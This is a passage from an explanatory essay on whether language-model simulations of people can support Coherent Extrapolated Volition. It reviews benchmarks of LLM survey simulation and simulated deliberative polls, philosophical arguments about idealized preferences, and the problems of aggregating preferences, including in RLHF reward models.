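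*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) treats these as separate tests and applies both to 12 experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data. A researcher who wants to survey fewer people needs twins that track individuals. By a standard statistical result, even an unlimited supply of twins reduces the number of people needed by at most a share $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between twins and people. With $\rho = 0.2$, a survey that would have needed 1,000 people still needs 960. A researcher who relies on the twins' average alone can reduce the number much further, but has no protection if that average is wrong.

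For forecasts about groups, the broadest test so far is SimBench. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets from more than 130 countries, covering moral dilemmas, risky choices, political opinions and jokes. They asked 45 language models what share of a group would choose each answer. In simplified form, the score compares the model's error with the error from assuming that every answer is equally popular:

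$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{model's error}}{\text{error of an even split}}\right).$$

If 80% of a group would divert a runaway train, a forecast of 50% is off by 30 percentage points. A model that forecasts 70% is off by 10, a third as much, and scores 67.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and most scored under 20. Ten scored below zero, which is worse than assuming an even split. All the top scorers date from early 2025 or before, and newer models may well do better. Larger models scored higher, and among eight models the scores correlated closely with results on a hard test of general knowledge and reasoning.

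Giving the models more time to reason made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with more time, perhaps because survey respondents rarely stop to think. This is a reason not to treat a model's long deliberation as the respondent's own.

The models were best at forecasting stated opinions and worse at forecasting choices, such as which gamble people take. They also did worse when Hu and colleagues asked about a specific group instead of the whole population. Performance fell most for groups defined by religious practice, by about 10 points, and least for men and women, by about 1. The researchers had picked questions on which groups differ a lot, so the typical drop is probably smaller. A separate problem is whose opinions a model reproduces when it has little information about a group.

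### Simulated people who agree too much

Simulated respondents are often too much alike. In the mega-study, the twins' answers varied less than those of the people they represented. Part of the reason is statistical. If what a forecaster knows about a person correlates at 0.2 with that person's answer, his best guesses will stay near the average and vary only a fifth as much as the real answers. These guesses are suitable for predicting each person's answer, but anyone who uses them to measure how much people disagree will underestimate it.

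Drawing answers at random from the model's probabilities would restore the variation only if the probabilities are right. The training that turns a base model into an assistant often makes them worse. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with versions trained to follow instructions. This training improved forecasts by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank as people became more divided, and on the most divisive questions the training made forecasts worse. The researchers' explanation is that a base model learns to cover the range of things people write, while an assistant learns to concentrate on the one answer its trainers would rate highest. Models were especially bad at predicting answers an assistant would not give, such as agreement with manipulative statements or conspiracy theories.

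Binz and colleagues found that this kind of training almost always made models worse at predicting the human choices in Psych-201. The average drop was small, but it grew with each generation of Alibaba's Qwen models, even as the base models improved. The researchers suspect that training for correct answers overwrites what a model had learned about human shortcuts and mistakes.

SimBench's highest scores went to assistants, which seems to contradict this, but the two projects tested different things. Psych-201 tests how much probability a model gives to one person's next response. In SimBench, assistants could state percentages for a whole group, which worked much better than reading the probabilities off the model directly. A large assistant may be good at estimating how a group's opinions divide but still be poor at simulating one of its members.

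Assistants simulate people as more reasonable than they really are. This shift comes from what a company rewarded during training and would be the same whoever the model was imitating, so it doesn't show what real people would want with more time to think. A builder who confused a generic human model with Yudkowsky's idealized generic human might still present the error as an improvement.

### Wording

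People's answers depend on how a question is worded, so a good model should respond to changes in wording as people do. Models have both ignored changes that affect people and reacted to changes that don't. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024) that the order and lettering of the options strongly influenced the answers of models from that period. When the researchers shuffled the options to correct for this, the answers looked close to random. Newer models may have largely overcome this problem, but researchers who use them should still shuffle the options and compare the answers.

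Centaur had the opposite problem when it was told to press J and kept responding as before. CORE's simulated participants also failed to reproduce a real effect of wording. People judge moral dilemmas differently depending on how the choice between acting and not acting is framed. An AI that used CORE to decide whether a question was fairly worded would wrongly conclude that the framing made no difference.

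### Decisions that no human has faced

A high score on familiar experiments is a poor guide to how well a model will do on new ones. Oh and Gobet fine-tuned fourteen models on Psych-101. All fourteen beat the best model without fine-tuning on familiar experiments, but only three did on 18 experiments from outside the collection. Size hardly mattered for the familiar experiments, where a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur, which has 70 billion, but larger models were clearly better on the new ones. Fine-tuning can still help with new tasks, as in the Psych-201 tests, where Centaur did better than the original Llama on tasks it had not trained on.

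Even the hardest of these tests needed decisions that people had already made to score the model against. Magic carpets were new to Centaur, but participants had already played the game that featured them. By contrast, nobody has yet had to vote on whether anyone with enough computing power may create conscious beings. A model can forecast an answer from what people have written about animals, slavery and science fiction, and the forecast may be good, but no survey or laboratory result can be used to measure its accuracy.

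Researchers could get closer by training a model only on text from before some new situation arose, asking it how people would respond, and comparing the forecast with what happened. For example, a model trained on text up to 2018 could forecast how many people would accept an order to stay at home during a pandemic. Accurate forecasts in many such cases would be much stronger evidence than accurate predictions in another thousand slot-machine games. But they would still cover only decisions that people later faced, and mostly their first reactions.

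The records also come from a narrow part of life. Most of the experiments in Psych-201 last less than an hour, and participants stand to gain or lose very little. Someone who takes a gamble for 4 points may behave differently when his house is at stake. A model that predicts choices perfectly will also reproduce people's mistakes, just like a brain decoder trained on choices.

Errors on a new question are also likely to be shared, so they would not cancel out across a large population. If one network produces eight billion digital twins, an error in how it models the question will make most of them wrong in the same direction. Because the twins are also too similar to each other, the mistake will look like consensus. Suppose people would split 55 to 45 over some unprecedented proposal, but the simulated population splits 95 to 5. An AI following CEV would treat that as agreement and do something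 almost half of humanity opposes.

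## Extrapolating from what people prefer now to what they would want

An AI that starts with a model of people's choices, including their mistakes, has to decide which parts of the model to correct before it can infer what people would want. The choices alone don't determine which parts those are. The AI then has to work out what each correction would change. Researchers have begun to test language models on an easier version of this second task, predicting how people's opinions shift when they spend a few days studying and discussing an issue, and the models have done badly so far.

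### Separating values from mistakes

Suppose Ruth picks tea whenever someone offers her tea or coffee. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | How much she values tea | How much she values coffee | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes tea and is competent | +1 | −1 | Picks the drink she values more |
| She likes coffee and is perverse | −1 | +1 | Picks the drink she values less |
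| She has no preference | 0 | 0 | Always takes tea |

An AI that believed the second explanation would serve her coffee for the rest of her life.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They divide a person into a *reward function* $R$, which scores how good each action is for her in each situation, and a *planner* $p$, which turns the scores into behaviour and contains all her skill, bias and forgetfulness. Her *policy* $\pi$, a complete account of what she would do in every situation, is then

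$$\pi = p(R).$$

An AI that watches her can learn $\pi$, but it has to work backwards from $\pi$ to her planner $p$ and reward function $R$. Every reward function fits, because for each one some planner turns it into $\pi$. Watching her for longer doesn't help, since the proof already assumes that the AI knows $\pi$ perfectly.

The perverse explanation is available for anyone. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every score as its opposite, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

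$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

and a person who pursues $R$ competently behaves exactly like one who pursues $-R$ perversely, even in situations that nobody has observed.

When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory. By this measure, the perverse explanation is about as simple as the competent one, because it adds only two minus signs. Some useless explanations are simpler than any sensible one, because they require no information beyond $\pi$. For example, an AI could conclude that Ruth values nothing and merely follows $\pi$, or that whatever she does is exactly what she wants at that moment.

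A sensible explanation would also have to state how strong each of her biases is. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that treats this effect as a bias has to include how it varies between goods. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it. Their whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any theory short.

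Most existing methods avoid the problem by assuming that people choose well apart from random slips. The probability of an action $a$ is then proportional to $e^{\beta R(a)}$, where a larger $\beta$ means fewer slips. If a man pays for a gym every year and never goes, such a method will infer that he values gym membership for its own sake.

People judge one another's wants fairly well and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions* about what counts as a plausible goal or a reasonable way to pursue it, which observation alone cannot supply. A very weak assumption, that people do not systematically defeat their own purposes, is enough to rule out the perverse Ruth. In practice, the difficulty is choosing between explanations that all look reasonable, such as whether a man who smokes values smoking or has a habit he would be better off without.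 People's assumptions differ in such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and a 1974 study in which participants disagreed about which answer to a gambling puzzle was rational. Some of those participants changed their minds after hearing an argument. Whoever builds the AI will have to choose among such assumptions, or choose whose judgement to copy.

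One way to find errors is to compare what people do with what they approve of. People usually discount the future more heavily in their choices than in their stated opinions. If both come from the same values, at least one is mistaken, though the comparison doesn't show which.

Armstrong later tried to specify the missing assumptions. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, his method starts from partial preferences, which are simple comparisons (A is better than B) within the person's own understanding of a situation. It sorts these by level, placing a wish for a cigarette at the bottom and a wish not to crave cigarettes above it. It then combines them from the top down, updating the procedure after each level. Giving priority to people's opinions about their own wants is also a normative assumption, though many smokers would accept it.

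### Whether brain data can supply the labels

Armstrong distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. *Black-box* knowledge covers what the agent does in response to every input. *White-box* knowledge also covers the internal steps that produce the response. *Structured white-box* knowledge adds labels that identify which parts are beliefs and which are preferences. A record of choices gives partial black-box knowledge, and a perfect brain scan would give white-box knowledge, but neither includes the labels.

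A scan would still rule out many explanations. It might show that Ruth's brain produces a signal for each drink, compares the two signals and selects the drink with the stronger one. But to conclude that she likes tea, the AI has to assume that a strong signal means liking, which the scan alone doesn't establish. Neuroscientists have good reason to assume this, because people report pleasure when such signals are strong and work to repeat the experience.

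Similar assumptions could help to label the remaining parts. Preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, so a part of the brain that updates with every glance around the room probably isn't storing a preference. Sudden changes in what someone values often accompany a personal crisis. A few such clues may be enough to identify beliefs, preferences and biases if they are fairly separate in the brain, but even a long list of examples may fail if they are thoroughly entangled. The evidence from brain research is mixed. Researchers could use activity in one small region to distinguish habitual from goal-directed behaviour, but could not agree on whether another region tracked value or mental effort.

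June Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* presents the most detailed plan for reading goals from a brain. The plan assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including the adult brains in it. The AI first looks for a decision algorithm whose steps match the causal processes in a person's brain and that explains her behaviour most compactly. It then works out what the symbols in that algorithm refer to, starting with her sensations and moving outwards to their causes.

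The requirement to match the brain's causal processes should exclude the idea that Ruth merely follows a list, because no brain works that way. It doesn't exclude the perverse Ruth so easily, because reversing the meaning of every signal leaves the causal structure unchanged. Ku also relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which interprets a system by treating it as a roughly rational agent. This stance would exclude the perverse Ruth, and it is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said was necessary.

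Ku then has to get from the goals a brain has to the goals it ought to have. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* defines a brain's rational utility function as the one its own decision algorithm would reach by making better decisions, without "unrelated distortions of value". A reader asked how anyone could measure such a distortion. The reply was that the better decisions are about what to value or how to decide, and that the person's own higher-order goals are the standard for judging them. This works well for a smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes, but less well for a woman whose strict upbringing convinced her that all her pleasures are shameful, because the method would use that conviction as the standard and discard the pleasures.

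Scanning only the brain may also leave out necessary information. A thermostat contains a metal strip that closes a switch when the temperature changes. An engineer who saw only the strip and the switch could not tell whether the device was meant to heat or cool the room, because that depends on whether the wire leads to a heater or an air conditioner. Similarly, an AI might need to know about Ruth's surroundings to understand what her wants are about. Ku's plan includes a model of the surroundings, but the proposals to scan people in a laboratory do not. Ku expects a practical AI to use approximations and ordinary data about people, but argues that it would still need an accurate definition of what it was approximating.

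### The four operations in CEV

Once an AI has labelled the parts of a person's decision-making, it can change them. Yudkowsky's definition of CEV lists four changes, and each requires different information.

| Operation | What a scan must reveal | What a generic human model must predict |
|---|---|---|
| Knew more | Which brain states are beliefs, and how plans change when a belief does | How people choose once they know things that hardly anyone in the data knew |
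| Thought faster | How the person reasons, in enough detail to continue the reasoning | Where long thought leads, from data that mostly record quick answers |
| Were more the people we wished we were | Which of their own traits and wants people would change | What people want after changes to themselves that few can make |
| Had grown up farther together | How people influence one another, which one person's scan cannot show | How a whole society's views develop over decades |

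Fred and the diamond are an easy case of knowing more, because he lacks only one fact. Yudkowsky also imagines asking a hunter-gatherer Fred how to program a safe AI. This Fred would need years of education, answers to moral questions he has never thought to ask, and perhaps greater intelligence. Different possible future Freds would probably design different AIs. Even so, the present Fred has relevant wishes, such as not wanting an AI to turn everything into paperclips.

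Thinking faster includes thinking longer and more cleverly. In Yudkowsky's example, someone plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought would see a much simpler way and prefer it. The goal stays the same, so a generic model could probably handle this case by solving the problem itself. Cases where longer thought changes the goal are harder. In Arbital's example, someone wants revenge on a rival family until a long conversation about what revenge does to societies persuades him to give it up. A model would have to predict whether the conversation would persuade him, which depends on him as well as on the quality of the argument.

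To work out the third operation, the AI has to know what kind of person someone wants to become. Arbital describes a campaigner who believes he wants to ban green shoes out of kindness. If he saw a full record of his emotions, he would discover how bitter he is about people who wear them and drop the campaign. A generic human model is poorly suited to working out who someone wants to become. If one man wishes he were more ambitious and another wishes he were less so, a model that averages them will show no wish to change. Arbital adds that greater self-control raises the question of which part of a person should control the rest.

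Yudkowsky included the fourth operation because he did not want the AI to predict what each person would become if they made all their decisions in isolation. People affect one another, and he hoped this influence would make them kinder. He conceded that social interaction is probably impossible to predict in full, but thought the same was true of a single person's volition.

### Spread, muddle and distance

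Yudkowsky proposed three measures to indicate when an extrapolation had become unreliable. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

*Spread* is unpredictability in the result. If the AI can predict only a 30% chance that you'll want a banana tomorrow, the result has spread. Extrapolating further can increase spread, because a person may not have decided what kind of life to lead, and hundreds of later choices may depend on that decision. It can also reduce spread, since someone undecided between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were a nicer person.

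*Muddle* is inconsistency, as when a person would not want the banana once he had it but would complain if he didn't get it. Arbital discusses someone who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No consistent ranking fits these choices, but a friend could still help her. He could let her choose from all three at once, or find out which she would enjoy most. He could also predict what she would ask for after learning that her preferences are circular, unless the answer depended heavily on how he explained it. Or he could leave the topping to her and make sure that nobody had poisoned the pizza, since her preference about that is consistent.

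*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. At a short distance, he would readily agree. At a medium distance, he would need a long education before the result seemed obvious. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky wanted the case for doing something to weaken much faster than the case for preventing something as distance and spread increased. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody today can understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

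All three measures depend on a model that represents its own uncertainty accurately. If a generic model gives a 30% chance that a person wants a banana, each person might want one on three days in ten, or three people in ten might always want one. Only the first case is spread in Yudkowsky's sense. Distance is the easiest of the three to check, at least when it is short, because someone can explain the result to the person and see whether he agrees.

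### Why a better-informed self should have a say

CEV assumes that what people would want if they were better informed should count for more than what they want now. The philosopher Peter Railton gave the best-known defence of a similar idea in 1986. He imagined a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated, and that milk would make him worse while clear liquids would help. Railton also imagined an idealized Lonnie, who knows everything about Lonnie's body and situation and reasons without error. On this account, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because the idealized Lonnie would want the real one to want them.

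Defining a person's good as what an idealized version of them would want for them explains how someone can be wrong about their own good without anyone else imposing values on them. An AI applying this definition has to distinguish what the idealized person would want for herself from what she would want for the real person. If Ruth enjoys detective novels, an idealized Ruth who knew every fact would know how they all end and have no wish to read one, but she would happily recommend one to the real Ruth. An AI that went by what the idealized Ruth wanted for herself would take the real Ruth's novels away.

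David Sobel objected in 1994 that nobody could have all the knowledge such a judge needs. To compare different lives, the idealized person must know what living each one is like. But part of what it is like to live in a closed religious community may be that you have never seriously imagined leaving, and someone who remembers a hundred other lives cannot experience that. If she lives through the lives in sequence, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones, and if she forgets each before starting the next, she cannot compare them. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that so much information would also change the person. The real Ruth might reasonably ask why she should follow the wishes of someone with a different character and concerns.

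In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith added that there are many reasonable-looking ways to idealize a person, that they may give different results, and that nothing about the person need make one of them correct. Even the order of learning could matter. If $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the effects of learning two things on a person's model $m$, the objection is that

$$E_a(E_b(m)) \neq E_b(E_a(m)).$$

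A juror who hears about a defendant's childhood before the details of the crime may end up with a different view of punishment from one who hears about the crime first. Ten such pieces of information can be presented in 3,628,800 different orders.

The best reply to the problem of order is to rely only on conclusions that people would reach after learning the facts in nearly any order. An AI could simulate a sample of orders, treat disagreement among the results as spread, and leave the questions on which they differ to the people concerned. Lonnie would choose clear liquids whichever facts he learned first. This reply suits CEV, which doesn't need a ranking of everything, but it may leave the AI with few conclusions about punishment, religion or the treatment of animals.

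It is harder to explain why an idealized self should have authority over the real person. Railton agreed that a person's good must be something that could matter to him, and Rosati proposed in 1996 that idealized conditions should count only if the real person, thinking calmly in ordinary circumstances, would accept them. Yudkowsky has a similar rule, under which the AI asks whether Fred wants a desire included in his volition before working out what follows from that desire. Rules like these keep the idealized self connected to the real one. People routinely accept the idealized self's authority when it differs little from the real one, as when the idealized Fred simply knows where the diamond is. However, Fred's opinion about which idealizations to accept may depend on how the AI phrases the question. Carlsmith concludes that at some point people have to decide for themselves what to value.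 If he is right, an AI cannot discover that decision with a better scanner or model, because the decision won't exist until the person makes it.

### Using recorded deliberation

*Deliberative polls* provide some evidence of how people's views change when they learn and think more. In this method, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in the 1980s, organizers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issue in small moderated groups, question competing experts, and then answer the survey again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) notes that average opinions often shift substantially and that participants learn measurable amounts. A deliberative poll in effect carries out three of CEV's operations on a small scale with real people, who know more, think longer and do so together.

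A simple formula cannot predict the shifts. In a classic model, each person $i$ moves to a weighted average of everyone's opinions,

$$x_i' = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j,$$

where the weights $w_{ij}$ are not negative and add up to 1 for each person. Nobody can then end up more extreme than the most extreme person at the start, and if enough people listen to one another, repeated rounds lead to consensus. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) cites real deliberations in which disagreement grew and others in which it shrank. It also finds that many mathematical models fail to explain opinion mixing, in which people change places along the range of opinion.

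In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed recording groups of citizens as they deliberate about questions of value, training a language model on the recordings, and having the model simulate deliberations about new questions. Early questions might include whether an AI should refuse to tell a racist joke or how it should answer someone who asks about abortion. Later ones might include which scientific research to pursue. Leike called this a step towards CEV and said the ideas were his own, not OpenAI's plan.

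His proposal has an advantage over models such as Centaur, because recordings of deliberation show people changing their minds. It also needs much less data about each person than emulated deliberation would, but it works only if the simulated citizens change their views as real ones do.

### Testing simulated deliberation

The most direct test used South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) built 498 simulated participants with each of six recent language models, using real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated participants answered a survey, read summaries of both sides' arguments, and held three rounds of discussion in groups of six. The table shows the share who favoured resuming construction,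 among those who took a side.

| Stage | Real panel | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 57.0% | 29% to 89% |
| After reading the arguments | 59.3% | 34% to 63% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 31% to 49% |

All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, whereas the real panel favoured resuming it. Assuming that the first survey result would hold would have produced an error of about 2 percentage points, but the models were wrong by 10 to 29. When Jang and colleagues told the simulated participants how their real counterparts had first answered, the final results improved, mainly because the simulated ones stuck to the side they had been given.

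All six models correctly stated what the panel had recommended when the researchers asked them directly, so a lack of information about the outcome cannot explain their failure. The researchers also tried a fictional name for the plant, in case this information was distorting the simulation, but no model came more than 2 points closer to the real panel.

Their other experiments suggest that the simulated participants were hardly deliberating with one another. In discussions of seven policy questions from Korean national surveys, between 35% and 50% of the participants simulated by GPT-6-sol, the study's main model, changed sides. But in five of the six models, the groups' final positions were nearly the same in a control condition where each participant saw only its own earlier remarks. In the nuclear experiment, the researchers presented the same opposing argument under different labels.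 Between 81% and 93% of participants switched sides when the argument was labelled as their own earlier remark. In every model, fewer switched when it was labelled as another participant's remark than when it had no label.

Reading the transcripts would not have revealed the problem. Two other language models rated the discussions as respectful and increasingly responsive over the rounds, but groups in which nobody changed their mind scored about as well as the rest.

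In a second test, on political hostility, *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) used America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 registered voters. Wali and Tayyab gave simulated versions of the voters the same briefing materials and compared changes in their answers to five questions about the opposing party, each on a scale from 0 to 10. A negative number means hostility fell.

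| Participants | Average change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Real voters | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

GPT-5.1 moved in the wrong direction, three models moved in the right direction but five to seven times too far, and DeepSeek V3 hardly moved. Wali and Tayyab think the models rely on stereotypes of how partisans behave. But when the researchers replaced the briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times as much as among real voters who had studied politics. Much of the apparent change of mind may therefore be a reaction to having any text before the question.

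Letting the simulated voters see one another's responses made GPT-5.1 more realistic and Gemini less realistic. GPT-5.1 moved in the wrong direction on 20% of hostility questions, down from 80%, but Gemini's shift grew from 6.5 to 18 times the human shift.

Both comparisons are somewhat unfair to the models. The Korean panel had a three-day session with experts and moderators, and the American voters also met for discussions, while most of the simulated voters only read. The American test used models that newer ones have since replaced, and neither team followed Leike's proposal to train a model on recorded deliberations. The Korean measure leaves out undecided people, so it misses anyone who formed an opinion for the first time. The results are strong evidence against relying on an ordinary language model to predict how a person would change their mind from a few facts about them, but much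 weaker evidence against using a model trained on thousands of recorded changes of mind, which nobody appears to have tested in this way.

### Present opinion as evidence about reflective opinion

A model could imitate today's opinions perfectly and still fail these tests. Suppose 60% of people now support some policy. On one hypothesis, $H_1$, about 60% would still support it after years of informed thought. On another, $H_2$, only 20% would. If both hypotheses predict the same survey answers today, then the ratio on the right of Bayes' rule is 1:

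$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid \text{data})}{P(H_2 \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(\text{data} \mid H_1)}{P(\text{data} \mid H_2)}.$$

Even if the AI has billions of survey answers, its estimate of what people would think on reflection comes entirely from its starting assumptions.

Human writing contains more than survey answers, so the ratio will rarely be exactly 1. People describe how they lost their faith or came to oppose the death penalty, and historians record how whole societies turned against slavery. But people who write about changing their minds are not a random sample, and neither are people who know a lot about a subject. If nuclear engineers support nuclear power more than other people do, learning about reactors may have persuaded them, or supporters may have been more likely to become engineers. Their opinions are consistent with both explanations, so a model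 fitted to those opinions cannot predict how the same education would affect everyone else. Deliberative polls give better evidence because the organizers choose participants at random and survey them before and after they deliberate.

Training on existing text can also make a model wrong about what reflection would produce. A commenter on *Alignment do what I would have wanted you to do* points out that any blueprint for a working fusion power plant on the internet today is fictional or wrong, because nobody yet knows how to build one. A model that predicts text well will therefore produce a convincing fake when asked for one. Similarly, there is no text by people who have thought for another fifty years. If a language model is asked what humanity would conclude after that long, the most likely continuation is what a present-day author would invent, including that author's opinions.

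## Averaging people into one model or combining many

Even if an AI could perfectly extrapolate what each person would want, it would still have to combine eight billion answers into one decision. A generic human model gives a single answer because the researchers who fit it have already merged many people into one, and their method may favour an option that most or even all of those people would reject. An AI that models people separately needs an explicit rule for combining their answers. If the rule takes account of how strongly people feel, the AI has to compare the strength of different people's feelings, which nobody knows how to measure.

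### The aggregation rule inside a generic human

Suppose 100 people have to choose between A and B. Fifty-one prefer A by 1 unit each, and the other 49 prefer B by 10 units each. Assume for now that a unit means the same for everyone. Researchers could describe the generic person in at least three ways.

| What the model predicts | Result | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| The most common choice | 51% choose A | A |
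| The median strength of preference | A by 1 unit | A |
| The average strength of preference | B by 4.39 units | B |

The most typical person picks A, but B has the higher total, 490 units to 51. All three predictions come from standard methods. Researchers get the median if they minimize the size of the model's errors, and the average if they minimize the squared errors. They would normally choose between the two based on how much extreme values should affect a forecast. When an AI acts on the result, the same choice also determines whether 51 people get something they mildly prefer or 49 get something they badly want.

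Models trained on recorded choices, such as Centaur, belong in the first row. If 51% of people choose A, a perfect model of this kind would predict 51% whether the other 49% cared a lot or hardly at all.

An average can also be something that nobody wants. If half a country wants to drive on the left and the other half on the right, the average position is the middle of the road, which everyone thinks is worse than either side.

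### A representative who disagrees with everyone

Economists have argued about a similar shortcut for decades. Many models of whole economies replace millions of consumers with one "representative individual", whose purchases equal their combined purchases. *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (Kirman, 1992) argues that this shortcut is unjustified and often gives wrong answers. Kirman notes that the representative may prefer situation *a* to situation *b* even though every person he represents prefers *b* to *a*. Michael Jerison constructed the first numerical example of this in 1984, with only two consumers.

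This is possible because the representative only has to buy what the group buys. In such an example, the group couldn't afford what it buys in either situation at the other's prices and income, so economists can't tell from those two purchases which one the representative prefers. They infer his ranking from what the group would buy in other situations, and the ranking that fits can be the reverse of everyone's own. So a generic model could predict a population's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about which of two outcomes is better for the people in it.

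Kirman also warned that a representative may react differently to a change than the group would. He cited a study of rules that limit how much investors can borrow to buy shares. Changing these rules affects only some investors, so a representative who matched the market before the change no longer matches it afterwards. Extrapolation has the same problem, because new information changes only some people's minds.

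Jackson and Yariv (2018) strengthened Kirman's case in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, which asked when a group's combined preferences have the same form as those of its members. When each person has their own share of something, this requires an assumption that economists almost never make, which is that everyone's utility rises in a straight line with the amount they get, so that a tenth sandwich is worth as much as the first.

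Otherwise, the combined person may have traits that none of the members have. In an earlier paper, Jackson and Yariv showed that people who each discount the future at a steady rate, but at different rates, do not add up to someone who is consistent over time. Suppose that for each year of delay, a reward loses 10% of its value to Ruth and 50% to Fred. The average weight they give to a reward after $t$ years is

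$$\frac{0.9^t + 0.5^t}{2}.$$

This average falls by 30% in the first year but by only about 10% between years 10 and 11. The generic person therefore seems impatient about this year and patient about the distant future, a pattern that psychologists usually take as a sign of poor self-control. An AI that corrected the generic person's biases would be correcting a weakness that neither Ruth nor Fred has.

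### Extrapolating before or after averaging

The order of the steps can reverse the answer. Imagine that people's views on some proposal run from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour), and that long reflection moves each person to the nearer extreme. At the start, 60% of people are at 0.2 and 40% are at −0.8. The average view is

$$0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times (-0.8) = -0.2.$$

An AI that builds one average person and lets that person reflect will get −1 and conclude that humanity is firmly against the proposal. If the AI instead lets everyone reflect separately, 60% will end at 1 and 40% at −1, so a majority is in favour and the average is 0.2.

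Averaging first also makes the result unstable. If the minority started at −0.29, the average would be just above zero and the generic person would end at 1. If the minority started at −0.31, the generic person would end at −1. When people reflect separately, the result is the same 60–40 split in both cases.

Averaging views before or after reflection gives the same result if reflection changes every view by the same straight-line formula, $E(x) = ax + b$. An example would be everyone moving 0.1 towards approval. Real deliberation is less regular, since disagreement sometimes grows and sometimes shrinks. The rule that people move to the nearer extreme is invented, but any rule that isn't a straight line can make the order matter.

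Instead of averaging people first, researchers could use a language model to simulate many different people, extrapolate each of them, and combine the results at the end. This works only if the simulated people differ in the ways real people do, and digital twins have so far reproduced those differences poorly.

### Reward models trained on pooled ratings

AI developers already build something like a generic human when they train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developers pool these choices and fit a *reward model*, which gives each response a score, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well. The usual method assumes that the chance of a rater preferring response $a$ to response $b$ depends on their scores $u(a)$ and $u(b)$:

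$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}.$$

This formula treats disagreement as noise around one common opinion. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, proves that when the disagreement is real and data is unlimited, the scores rank responses by their *Borda count*. In this setting, that voting rule, proposed by Jean-Charles de Borda in the 18th century, ranks each response by how often, on average, people prefer it to the alternatives.

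The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) includes a short proof. When the model fits as well as possible, the average share of comparisons it expects a response to win equals the share the response really wins:

$$\text{Borda}(a) = \text{average over } b \text{ of } \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}.$$

The right-hand side increases with $u(a)$, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The central equation appears in a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking players in tournaments.

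A Borda count doesn't measure how much anyone cares. Siththaranjan and co-authors imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give that information a low score. This saves most users a few seconds of reading but hides from the others how they could afford college. More representative raters would help only partly, because students who need the grant may be a minority of the population too.

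The count also depends on which alternatives are on the list. With only A and B, A wins 51% of comparisons and gets the higher score. Suppose C, a slightly worse copy of B, is added. The 51 people rank the options A, B, C and the 49 rank them B, C, A. A still wins 51% of its comparisons, but B wins 49% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 74.5%. B now has the higher score even though nobody has changed their mind. This result doesn't depend on B's higher total, and B would still win if the 49 barely cared.

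Near-copies are common in this kind of training because language models often produce several versions of the same answer. One remedy is to give less weight to responses that closely resemble others, but developers then have to decide what counts as close.

Real reward models can do worse than a Borda count because they cannot score each response independently. They calculate scores from features of the text, using the same parameters for every response. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a simple class of these models can rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the lower-ranked one. This is close to Kirman's argument. The proof does not show how common such cases are.

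### Keeping the disagreement

Siththaranjan and his co-authors proposed that a reward model learn a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range would show developers that people disagree about a response or have judged it by different standards.

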